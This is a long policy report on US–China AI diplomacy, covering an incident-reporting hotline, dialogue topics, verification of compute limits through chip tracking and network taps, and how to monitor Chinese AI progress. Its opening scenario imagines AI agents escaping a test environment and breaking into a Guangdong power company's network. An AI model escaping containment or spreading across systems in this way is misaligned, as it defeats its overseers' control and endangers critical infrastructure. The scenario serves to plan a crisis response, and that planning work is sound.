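Imagine that at 3 a.m. on a Saturday in Washington, an American company discovers that AI agents it was testing left their test environment nine hours earlier. They have spread through rented servers in Singapore and are now inside the office network of an electricity company in Guangdong. It is mid-afternoon there, and the electricity company's staff can see an intruder using American tools. They assume the US military sent it.

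A government can't pass anything through the channel until the company tells it about the intrusion. California's law on frontier AI gives companies 15 days to report most serious incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure about an hour to report a serious breach. Beijing could therefore hear about the intrusion well before Washington did. The channel would be of little use unless American companies had to report within an hour or two.

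*The first message.* The duty officer at CISA finds that the incident meets the definition, because the agents have crossed the border, nobody has stopped them, and the victim could mistake them for a state attack. The officer sends the form without waiting for lawyers. It lists the servers the agents are using and the fingerprints of their files. The agents got in through a previously unknown flaw in common software, and describing it would help China protect itself but would also let China use the flaw in attacks. The officer therefore names the product to disconnect and tells only the software's maker how the flaw works.

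*The reply.* A Chinese duty officer acknowledges the message within half an hour and passes the markers to the electricity company. Beijing has good reason to wonder whether the message is a cover story for a real attack, since a deliberate attacker could also claim an accident. The list of servers is more persuasive than the claim itself, because an attacker would be unlikely to hand over the means of stopping its own operation.

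The next day, the American side reports that the company has shut down the servers in Singapore with help from the government there, and the Chinese side reports whether the agents have gone. A fuller account goes to the next round of the dialogue, where the two sides can add the case to a shared record.

Now suppose the channel runs through the Treasury, and nobody sees the message until Monday. By then, the Guangdong company has cut off part of its network, Chinese state media have blamed the Pentagon, and American officials are wondering whether to admit anything.

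### Which topics are worth the price

Incident reporting is the easiest subject to discuss because each side reveals little that the other could use. The other subjects vary considerably in difficulty. The last column of the table is a judgement about what to do in the next year.

| Topic | Benefit | What the US gives away | What China gives away | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals and terrorists | High, since neither government wants it | How it detects attacks | How its open models reach criminals | Discuss now, starting with biology |
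| Testing before release | High if it changes what developers do | Test methods, some of which reveal dangerous skills | How little its developers test | Exchange methods, not questions or results |
| Human control | Modest until somebody defines the terms | Some freedom to automate | The same | Ask officials for definitions |
| Security of weights | High against criminals, low between the two states | How it guards its models from a likely thief | Its own weak points | Publish general advice for everyone |
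| Limits on development | Potentially the highest | Part of its lead | The chance to catch up | Prepare quietly; it needs reliable checks |

The United States and China seem to share an interest in preventing AI misuse, but cooperation would be harder on cyberattacks than on biology. American officials blame many cyberattacks on groups that work for the Chinese state, so a joint effort against "non-state" hackers would begin with an argument about who counts as non-state. Biology avoids most of this problem. Neither government would benefit if a small group made a pathogen with the help of a downloaded model, and the two could compare how companies that sell synthetic DNA should screen orders without discussing secret details of any AI model.

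Testing is the natural next step after incident reporting. Gilad Abiri argues in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that notification works only after something has gone wrong, so the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. He thinks an idea that has become American policy is an obstacle. China could act on such an exchange more easily than the US because it already requires assessments of public services.

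The best-known advice on running such talks comes from Graham Webster and Ryan Hass. In *A Roadmap for a US–China AI Dialogue*, which the Brookings Institution published four months before the Geneva meeting, they urged the governments to limit the agenda to questions the two sides had some hope of settling. The Geneva meeting supports this advice, because it covered AI in general and so gave each side room to repeat its complaints. A narrow agenda also lets officials send people who know the subject.

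But narrow talks can leave out the most important risk. If loss of control is the greatest danger, even a well-run exchange on DNA screening will do little to address it. Engineers in a Chinese delegation may also be unable to say anything without political backing. The American side should therefore ask for a senior CAC official to attend with technical staff, and should send CAISI's testers along with Treasury officials. A standing agenda item on how each side would recognise loss of control would keep the two sides discussing it with little extra effort.

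### Whether talking helps China too much

One of the two main worries among sceptics in Washington is that talks leak knowledge, because a developer can learn from a good test for dangerous hacking skills which skills to train. This is a sound reason to keep test questions and unpublished safety techniques out of the talks, but a much weaker reason not to meet. Chinese developers already learn far more by distilling American models than they could from a day's discussion of how to write an incident form.

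Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks also give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They had an interest in defending dialogue, but their claim is plausible because outsiders know so little about unreleased Chinese models and which agency would respond to an accident.

The other worry is that China will talk to gain time. Talks would give it time only if the US held something back while they lasted. The US has not done so on any large scale this autumn, and it brought in its toughest rule on rented chips between two summits. But the possible delay in acting against Megaspeed suggests that it may be tempted. The simplest protection is to offer China nothing just for continuing to talk and to set a deadline for each product of the talks. If neither side has staffed the channel by the spring of 2027, the sceptics will have a much better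 case.

### Unofficial talks and what they have changed

A Track 2 dialogue brings together experts who do not officially represent their governments. They can suggest ideas that officials could not, and the Chinese participants often report back to influential people. It is much harder to show that a particular meeting changed anything.

Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Western and Chinese computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own. Their statement may well have helped spread the phrase "red lines", which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI used in their 2025 framework. But the red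 lines have not restrained developers, and models from both countries can now complete a simulated attack on a company network unaided.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is older, dating from 2019, and focuses on national security. Its members, who have included the retired American general John Allen and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, argued for keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions years before Biden and Xi agreed on that in Lima. The idea was already in circulation by then, since the US, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, so the dialogue more likely helped by showing American officials what wording Beijing could accept. It also produced a shared glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, which anyone drafting an incident form will need.

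The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from Tsinghua and from the leading American companies. It sorts safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It points out that competitors can have good reasons to share some of this work, as rival aircraft makers share safety information. There is no clear evidence that any company or government has redirected funding because of it. It is useful as a list of research topics that both Americans and Chinese have already accepted.

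In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues considered whether working together in each research area would advance dangerous capabilities, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They found the least risk in verification methods and shared protocols. Much other safety research is riskier to share, because a technique for understanding or steering a model can also make it more capable.

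Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) studies a nuclear precedent, when the US helped rivals make their nuclear weapons safer. A simple idea can be shared in a conversation or a published speech, while a complex device requires long and detailed contact between engineers, which makes officials nervous. By that reasoning, advice such as "keep agents under test off the internet" can be shared with Beijing immediately, but joint work on controlling a particular frontier model would need far more trust than exists.

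Much useful exchange needs no dialogue, because a safety paper posted online reaches Chinese and American developers on the same day. Meetings are still useful for sharing what papers leave out, such as which precautions failed. China has reportedly advised its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the US, so these meetings are better held in third countries.

After a year, anyone funding or joining a Track 2 dialogue should ask for a traceable result, such as a phrase in an official text or a test that a developer has adopted. Optimism among participants is not enough. Yuyuan Tantian found people on both sides more hopeful in the autumn than a few months earlier, but the next official round did not take place.

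### What other governments can do

Unlike the United States, the European Union can, at least on paper, require Chinese developers to test their models. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models, and report serious incidents to the European Commission, wherever the company is based. Publishing the weights does not exempt them. The Commission could therefore demand information from Alibaba or DeepSeek that American officials can only request. Enforcement will be difficult against a company with no European office whose model anyone can download, but a company that wants European customers has a reason to comply.

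Britain's strengths are testing AI models and bringing countries together. Its AI Security Institute already tests Chinese open-weight models and could invite Chinese testers to work jointly on one of them. Both sides could compare methods without exposing a secret model. Britain invited China to the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, over the objections of some British politicians, and China signed the declaration. But Beijing will bear in mind that Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners.

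Singapore is on good terms with both powers and has hosted researchers from each. Chinese companies rent computers there, so a runaway agent might well pass through, as in the Guangdong example. Singapore's cyber agency already works with CISA, and its computer emergency team belongs to the same Asia-Pacific network as China's. If China stopped responding to the United States, Singapore could pass on a list of dangerous addresses within minutes. Preparing for this would take little more than an agreed format and a few exercises, which could begin without waiting for Trump and Xi.

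Smaller governments can raise subjects that Washington and Beijing avoid. In Beijing, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers issued a joint statement supporting continued dialogue about export controls and international governance of military AI, with a role for the UN. Elbalad News, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that the Dutch minister also opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on chipmaking tools. That helps explain why Beijing welcomed him. It also shows a risk for Washington, because Beijing may use such talks to divide the US from its allies. The allies can limit the damage by telling each other beforehand what they will raise and by keeping export controls out of any deal on safety.

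They may also have to choose how closely to align with Washington. When the US signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries in November, the Chinese foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive "small circles", according to China News Service. A country inside such a group can still talk to Beijing about accidents, but will find it harder to present itself as neutral.

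## Designing an agreement that each side can check

Limits on AI development could reduce catastrophic risk more than anything else the United States and China might discuss, but neither government will accept them unless it can verify that the other is complying. How well verification works depends mainly on what the agreement limits, because a violation that requires a building full of chips is easier to detect than one that requires only a change of software.

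### What a violation would look like

| Limit on | What a violation looks like from outside | Outlook for checking |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs above a set size | Thousands of chips drawing power day and night for weeks | Good for the largest runs |
| Total compute | More chips than the country declared | Fair, since chip factories are few but existing chips are scattered |
| Automated AI research | A data centre running models as usual | Poor without records of what the chips compute |
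| Release without tests | A new model on sale with no test record | Good for public releases, poor for use inside a company |
| Military uses | A drone or command system like any other | Very poor |

Automated research is hard to detect because it uses the same models and chips as ordinary business. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, treats the secret use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose as the hardest violation to catch. Research by people can be just as hard to detect. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. No known technique could find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually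 need larger clusters, which are easier to find.

A weapon that waits for human approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of code, and its owner could change that code after an inspection. The US–China understandings on human control would therefore be very hard to check.

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer may be able to train one model across many small sites. In the simplest method, which could start immediately, each country declares its chips, and foreign inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure none leave the building.

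Chips could also report their own location. Trusted servers would send a chip a message and time its reply, which the chip would sign with a secret key stored inside it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within two milliseconds must be within 200 kilometres of it, since the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from Beijing would take at least 45 milliseconds. The weakness is that anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device in Singapore, which would reply in the chip's place.

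American companies may soon have to check where their chips are to prevent smuggling under the proposed Chip Security Act, and could do so through inspections, company declarations or location signals. The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but a sponsor of the bill says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has since said it will require some overseas cloud companies to use its tracking tool, which already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

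That tool was not built to withstand a government determined to cheat, and an agreement would have to cover Huawei's chips too. Beijing is also suspicious of American tracking. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip.

Inspectors also have to look for undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how large a hidden data centre must be before it stands out. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. One with 1,000 has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

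Electricity records have similar limits. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, but so does a cryptocurrency mine, and a foreign government would need the local power company's cooperation to see the records. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million of the world's 20 million AI chips may have no traceable owner. They could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents that a government had deliberately hidden.

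### Recording what the chips compute

Counting chips does not show whether a company is using them to train a forbidden model or to serve customers. Cankaya proposes a way to find out without revealing company secrets.

1. Inspectors attach network taps, devices that copy the data passing between servers.
2. The taps turn each record into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the record. Only the hashes go to the other country, and the data stays with its owner.
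3. The other country later picks some hashes at random. The owner must feed the matching data into a sealed computer on the site.
4. The sealed computer reruns the work and gives only an answer agreed in advance, such as whether an approved model did it.

Random checks are powerful because a large violation leaves many records. If inspectors check a fraction f of the records and a violation produces n of them, the chance of catching it is

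1 − (1 − f)^n.

If a violation left 5,000 records, checking one record in 1,000 would catch it more than 99 percent of the time. This assumes that the taps record everything and that the sealed computer can detect the violation from any one of those records.

False alarms may be the harder problem. Cankaya expects such a system to check millions of pieces of work a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would produce false alarms every day. The two governments would need a procedure for telling a faulty cable from a secret training run. People would also have to guard the equipment, because a capable state could defeat any seal.

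*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternative ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Security features inside the chips could reveal the most, but each country would have to trust chips that its rival might have tampered with. Sensors outside the chips could measure power use, so that inspectors could check whether it matches the declared work, though researchers have not yet solved all the technical problems.

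### Asking people

A secret project needs skilled staff, and Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI. An agreement could let inspectors interview them and reward those who report violations. Scher suggests as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer who exposed a state project would risk far more than a job, so the reward might have to include asylum for the whole family. Even then, Beijing would probably learn more about American companies from whistleblowers than Washington would about Chinese ones.

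The table compares the main checks.

| Check | Maturity | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Usable now if the host agrees | Inspectors and access | Misses undeclared chips |
| Location signals | In commercial use, but not secure against a state | Probably low | A stolen key can fake a location |
| Satellites and power records | Usable now for large sites | Low for satellites | Misses small or well-hidden sites |
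| Network taps | Pilot projects | Target of under 10 percent of the hardware's price | Nobody has shown that they withstand a state |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable soon, with many precedents | Rewards and protection | Depends on the staff's loyalty and fear |

The cost given for network taps is Cankaya's target, not a measured figure. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* that it is building a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, is testing devices on H100 servers while a government-funded team tries to defeat them. Amodo is describing its own product, so the published results of the Lucid project will be better evidence.

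Using several checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation would together catch it 88 percent of the time. But a state good at keeping secrets might defeat all three at once, and their combined chance of catching a violation would then be little better than 50 percent.

### A limit on training compute, with numbers

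*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The 10^24 limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Koopmanschap and Barten list other proposals with limits of 10^25 and 10^27.

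The number of chips and days needed to break a limit of C operations is

chips × days = C / (s × u × 86,400),

where s is a chip's top speed in operations per second, u is the share of that speed it achieves, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Assume that an H100 has a top speed of 10^15 and achieves 40 percent of it. A run of 10^24 operations then takes about 29,000 chip-days. The table shows how many hidden H100s would be enough.

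| Time to finish | Limit of 10^24 | Limit of 10^25 | Limit of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 960 | 9,600 | 960,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 1 year | 79 | 790 | 79,000 |

These figures are for one successful run on well-connected chips. Failed experiments would add to them, and less precise arithmetic could roughly halve them. If the cheater spread the chips across several sites and slow connections cut u to 10 percent, it would need four times as many chips.

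A government could therefore break the strictest limit in a month with 960 chips, which would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices and draw about 1 megawatt. Satellites would probably not detect them. China could easily spare that many, since smugglers had brought in an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The loosest limit would be the easiest to enforce, because breaking it within a year would take 79,000 chips and about 80 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide. But it would also give the least protection, since it would allow a developer to use 250 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 took.

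Each year, better training methods reduce the compute needed to violate an agreement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold annually. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train now would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Their draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Those chips would need five years for a training run of 10^24 operations, but after a year and a half of such progress they could train an equally capable model in one year. The draft therefore also restricts research, although research is much harder to check than chips.

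Checks also have to be fast. A declared data centre with 10,000 H100s could exceed the strictest limit in three days, so monthly inspections would come too late. Inspectors would need continuous records and the right to stop a run.

### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

Arms control is a useful guide where AI depends on large facilities and a few suppliers, as frontier training does. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, and three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory much as nuclear inspectors track uranium. China's growing chip industry makes this somewhat harder, but the country also has few advanced factories.

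The comparison is weaker for facilities with many uses. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) contrasts missile silos, which satellites can see, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. That ambiguity helps explain why the treaty banning biological weapons still has no inspection body. AI falls between the two, because a data centre is easy to see but can serve businesses, scientists and spies at the same time.

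The ease of copying AI models and the rapid gains in training efficiency have no close nuclear parallel. Destroying a bomb removes it, but a trained model can survive on a few hard drives. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability also falls by two-thirds every year, with no similar fall in the plutonium needed for a bomb. Uppsala University (2026) notes that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, while AI inspectors would have to keep revising their rules.

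A right to inspect may also go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever demanded one. Such a demand amounts to a public accusation, so routine or random inspections would probably be more useful for AI.

### The political objections

Distrust gives governments a reason to verify an agreement, but it also makes them argue about how much verification is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to enforce a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, and Daley points out that neither came from the science. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections. American and Chinese negotiators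 could avoid some of this argument by agreeing at the start how large a violation the checks must detect, and how quickly.

Fear of espionage is reasonable, because an inspector who counts chips and measures their activity also learns how fast a country could mobilise its compute and where its military work takes place. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and doubt leads to demands for more access. Lawfare explains that cryptography can help by letting a country prove that it ran an agreed program on secret data while showing only the result. But cryptography does not hide where the data centre is or how many people work there.

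Military data centres are the hardest case. A government could cheat in them if an agreement exempted them, but the armed forces would probably oppose an agreement that covered them. One compromise would be to exempt a fixed number of chips. On the assumptions above, 10,000 exempt H100s would need almost eight years to exceed a limit of 10^27 operations, but only three days to exceed a limit of 10^24.

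American politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. His objection applies more to a UN inspectorate than to a bilateral deal in which the US and China inspect each other's sites. But VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for* reports that Trump does not want to share the US lead with China, and that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations currently allow.

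China would have reason to refuse an agreement that preserved the American lead. In 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to cement American dominance. The Chinese government would see a cap in much the same way if it let American companies keep better models while stopping Chinese companies from catching up.

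### What Chinese experts have said

At a 2024 meeting in Venice of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, participants including the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for research into ways for states to verify safety claims made by developers and by other states.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), published on 24 November, is the most detailed joint work. Its co-authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. The paper discusses how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check. It divides verification into approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and concludes that practical arrangements need more testing and the involvement of government and industry. Although the paper shows that experts from both countries can agree on a research agenda, it does not show that Beijing would admit inspectors.

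### Steps that need less trust

The two sides could adopt matching domestic rules without foreign inspectors. Each government could require its own developers to register large training runs, keep records that nobody can secretly alter, and report serious incidents. The incident channel will need those reports anyway. Neither government could be sure that the other enforced its rules, but the records would already exist if the two later agreed to exchange them.

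Shared testing standards are another modest step. Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers exchanging approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities one of the most valuable possible results of US–China engagement. Both countries could run the same harmless test on the same open-weight model and compare scores. If the scores differed, they could find out why before either had to rely on the other's results.

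Daley also considers an agreement to give advance notice of large training runs without limiting them. It would reduce the danger of surprise and let inspectors test their methods while the stakes were lower. It would not directly make the models safer, and a country that expected a lasting advantage from secrecy would have little reason to join.

The technical work can start before any of these agreements. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban treaty, but AI is changing too fast to wait that long. American and Chinese engineers could begin with one rack of older chips in Singapore, running an open model that neither country needs to protect. The two teams would take turns trying to hide a training run from each other.

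## Running a team that follows AI in China

An estimate of the capability gap, such as seven months, can be out of date after the next big release. So anyone deciding on pacing, chip sales or talks with Beijing needs people who keep following AI in China.

### Start from the client's decisions

An AI company mostly wants to know how long it can test a model before a Chinese rival releases one as capable, and how much to spend on preventing theft and distillation. A foundation chooses which research and unofficial dialogues to fund. A government unit advises on export licences, prepares for talks and decides when to warn hospitals about new hacking tools. A think tank makes no such decisions itself, so it should name the official it hopes to persuade.

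Knowing which decision its work is meant to inform helps a team ignore distractions. In the week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) told British readers that the OpenAI agent's break-in at Hugging Face was more important news than Washington and Beijing's argument over whose models to use. That was sensible advice for Britain, which has no rival to K3.

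Five people can cover the field: a policy analyst who reads Chinese easily, a machine-learning engineer, a chip specialist, a lawyer who knows Chinese regulation and American export controls, and a former diplomat. A team that can afford only two should hire the analyst and the engineer and pay the others by the day.

A team that uses machine translation still needs an analyst. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security, so a document about "AI *anquan*" may concern runaway models, leaked data or political rumours. An analyst has to read the rest of the document to find out which.

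The engineer's job is to try new models instead of relying on published scores. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Ten of Nvidia's H200 chips would barely hold them, so most teams will rent access. Renting from an American host rather than from Moonshot, K3's developer, also keeps Moonshot from seeing the team's questions.

### What to read and whom to rely on

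The websites of the CAC, the State Council and the standards committee TC260 carry most of the rules and drafts. Companies' financial accounts are an underused source. MiniMax, for example, is listed in Hong Kong and has to publish audited figures. Executives of listed companies also answer analysts' questions on public calls. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted on one of these calls that training of the company's models would slow down. His statement is better evidence than the same claim from an anonymous executive, because he made it under his own name and had a reason to sound confident.

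Several translation projects save a small team a lot of work. China Law Translate covers laws and drafts, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates policy documents and technical papers, and Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI translates Chinese commentary. But translators pick what seems important or striking, so someone who reads only translations gets a skewed sample.

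Other organisations are strong on particular questions:

- Epoch AI has the longest consistent record of the capability gap and publishes detailed estimates of chip output.
- CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute can test American models with their safeguards switched off, which almost nobody else can do.
- The Institute for Progress is good on rented and smuggled compute, though it also campaigns for controls.
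- Concordia AI knows Chinese developers' safety work from the inside. It is based in Beijing, so it can't be as blunt about the government as a foreign critic. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with its chief executive, Brian Tse, is a useful corrective to the belief that nobody in China cares about AI safety.
- MERICS and Trivium China follow ministries and regulations.
- ChinaTalk is quick and argumentative. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, recorded the week K3 came out, its writers were already discussing whether Beijing could stop a dangerous model before its developer published the weights.

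### Eight indicators

Each indicator in the table is tied to a decision. The thresholds are judgements, and a team should set its own before the news arrives. The five-month threshold in the first row is roughly the sum of a three-month reserve and the 1.6 months by which, on the earlier estimate, halving American development compute would shorten the American lead.

| Indicator | Source | How often | Reading that matters | Decision it changes |
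|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | CAISI, Epoch AI and one private test | Every major release | Under five months on two measures | Advise against halving development compute without a deal |
| Domestic chip output | Epoch AI; reports of factory yields | Quarterly | Over 5 percent of Nvidia's, using only Chinese HBM | Stop counting on chip controls to preserve the lead |
| Rented compute | Commerce Department notices; earnings calls | Monthly from February 2027 | Large training runs abroad without licences | Pay for enforcement before writing new rules |
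| Pooled compute | State procurement notices; company accounts | Quarterly | Several developers' chips go to one state project | Treat China as racing and review any plan to pace alone |
| Release policy for weights | Developers' model pages | Every major release | Two leading developers keep their best models closed | Make access for foreign testers a priority in talks |
| Published safety tests | Developers' reports; Concordia AI | Every major release | No biology results for a model near the frontier | Plan defences as if it could help make a pathogen |
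| Binding Chinese rules | CAC and State Council websites | Weekly | Developers must test for dangerous abilities before release | Propose matching rules |
| Use of the incident channel | Officials on both sides | Monthly | No named offices or test messages by spring 2027 | Prepare a route through Singapore |

The number to watch for chips is memory yield. Hindustan Times reports that the Chinese manufacturer CXMT has started making HBM3, a type of memory that South Korean suppliers began shipping in 2022, but that only a fifth of its output is usable. If that share rose to two-thirds, possibly within a year, the same factory would supply more than three times as many chips.

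The tests behind the first indicator have to change over time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against comparing all past models on one fixed set, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. The table deliberately omits market share. By July 2026 seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, which aiproem, in *Virtual Fireside*, attributes to price rather than capability.

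### Updating on Kimi K3

In mid-July 2026 a careful team would have put the gap at about seven months, give or take 1.5. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. Its own launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, said that K3 still trailed Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. In a passage on optimising kernels (small programs that make chips run efficiently), the company also said that K3 had competed with Fable 5 and "substantially outperformed" Sol. Fortune (2026) repeated that phrase as if it described the whole model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute called his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

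There were already reasons to treat Moonshot's benchmark results for K3 with caution. scaling01 pointed out that the company's 35 benchmarks included nothing on hacking or biology and no serious mathematics. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* noted that the tests used three different agent programs, so the models were not tested under identical conditions. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks.

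Several independent observers had reasonable estimates within days. Interconnects suggested three to five months, and thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, said at least four months and probably six. Scaling01 got about five months from Epoch AI's index but 1.5 months from Artificial Analysis's.

A simple way to combine an old estimate with a new one is to weight each by 1/s², where s is its typical error in months:

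new estimate = (m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²).

The old estimate was m₀ = 7 months, with s₀ = 1.5. Combining it with the Epoch-based figure of 5.3 months, with an error of 2, gives 6.4 months. Using the 1.5-month figure instead, with the same error, would have given 5.0, right at the threshold for changing the advice on pacing. This is why the table requires two measures. Artificial Analysis's index also deserved less trust on this question because agent work and short coding problems made up 58 percent of it.

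After the British and American hacking tests of 23 July, a team should have revised its separate estimate of how far K3 lagged in hacking, where the gap was much larger, and barely changed its general estimate. Moonshot's release of the weights at the end of the month changed the advice on misuse more than any score did.

By late November, Fable 5.2 and the revised Artificial Analysis index had made the gap look much wider. A gap measured in points justifies only a modest correction, back to about seven months. The forecast for 2027 should have moved further because of the new limits on rented chips and distillation.

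Teams should also write down forecasts in a form they can check. In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie of Z.ai replied that it "won't take that long". Fortune thought Moonshot's K3 had shortened Musk's timeline. But according to Hindustan Times, Musk had predicted a model as capable as Fable, and Moonshot said K3 was not as capable.

### Errors that keep coming back

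Perhaps the most common mistake is treating China as one actor. Dean Ball of OpenAI was surprised that the Chinese government allowed Moonshot to publish K3, and attributed this mostly to strategic blindness, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. He may be right, but it is also possible that nobody in Beijing made a decision, since no binding rule required an official to judge whether the weights were too dangerous to release.

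People also project their own side's motives. Ball's other explanation for open weights, that Chinese developers lack the chips to serve many customers themselves, is probably closer to the truth, but an American used to thinking about a race can see a plan to ruin American companies. *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, 2026) argues that calling it a race obscures the two countries' different aims. Chinese commentators similarly misread American motives. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes experts who see both sides of the American debate about pacing as attempts to contain China, which leaves out Americans who simply fear the technology.

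Self-reported scores misled people again a month after K3. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) reported Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 had beaten Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark. But Zhipu's own figures put GLM-5.3 behind Mythos 5 by 24 points on ExploitBench.

Evidence chosen to suit a policy is harder to spot, because each item may be true. In June, David Sacks argued against heavy regulation, estimating that the US was six to nine months ahead. By 2 July, The Next Web (2026) reported, he considered GLM-5.2 as good as the American models then available. After K3 he warned that the US was in danger of losing the race, again to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He may honestly have changed his mind about the gap as new models came out, but his advice stayed the same. Supporters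 of chip controls can make the same mistake if they take a wide gap as proof that controls work and a narrow one as proof that they need tightening. It helps to ask, before the next release, what result would change the recommendation.

Many Western analysts never see the debate in Chinese. Three weeks after parity made American headlines, 凤凰网's *与美国AI竞争，中国遇到哪些困难？* (2026) carried an interview with Fudan University professor Cai Cuihong, who listed what was still holding Chinese AI back, from core technology to international reach. She also argued that American pressure on Chinese models could backfire by turning China's effort to catch up with closed American models into a competition over open ones.

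Interviews can reveal views that people won't put in print. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics* reports that officials insist China has no interest in American chips, but analysts in China admit privately that companies will suffer badly without them.

### Legal and personal risks

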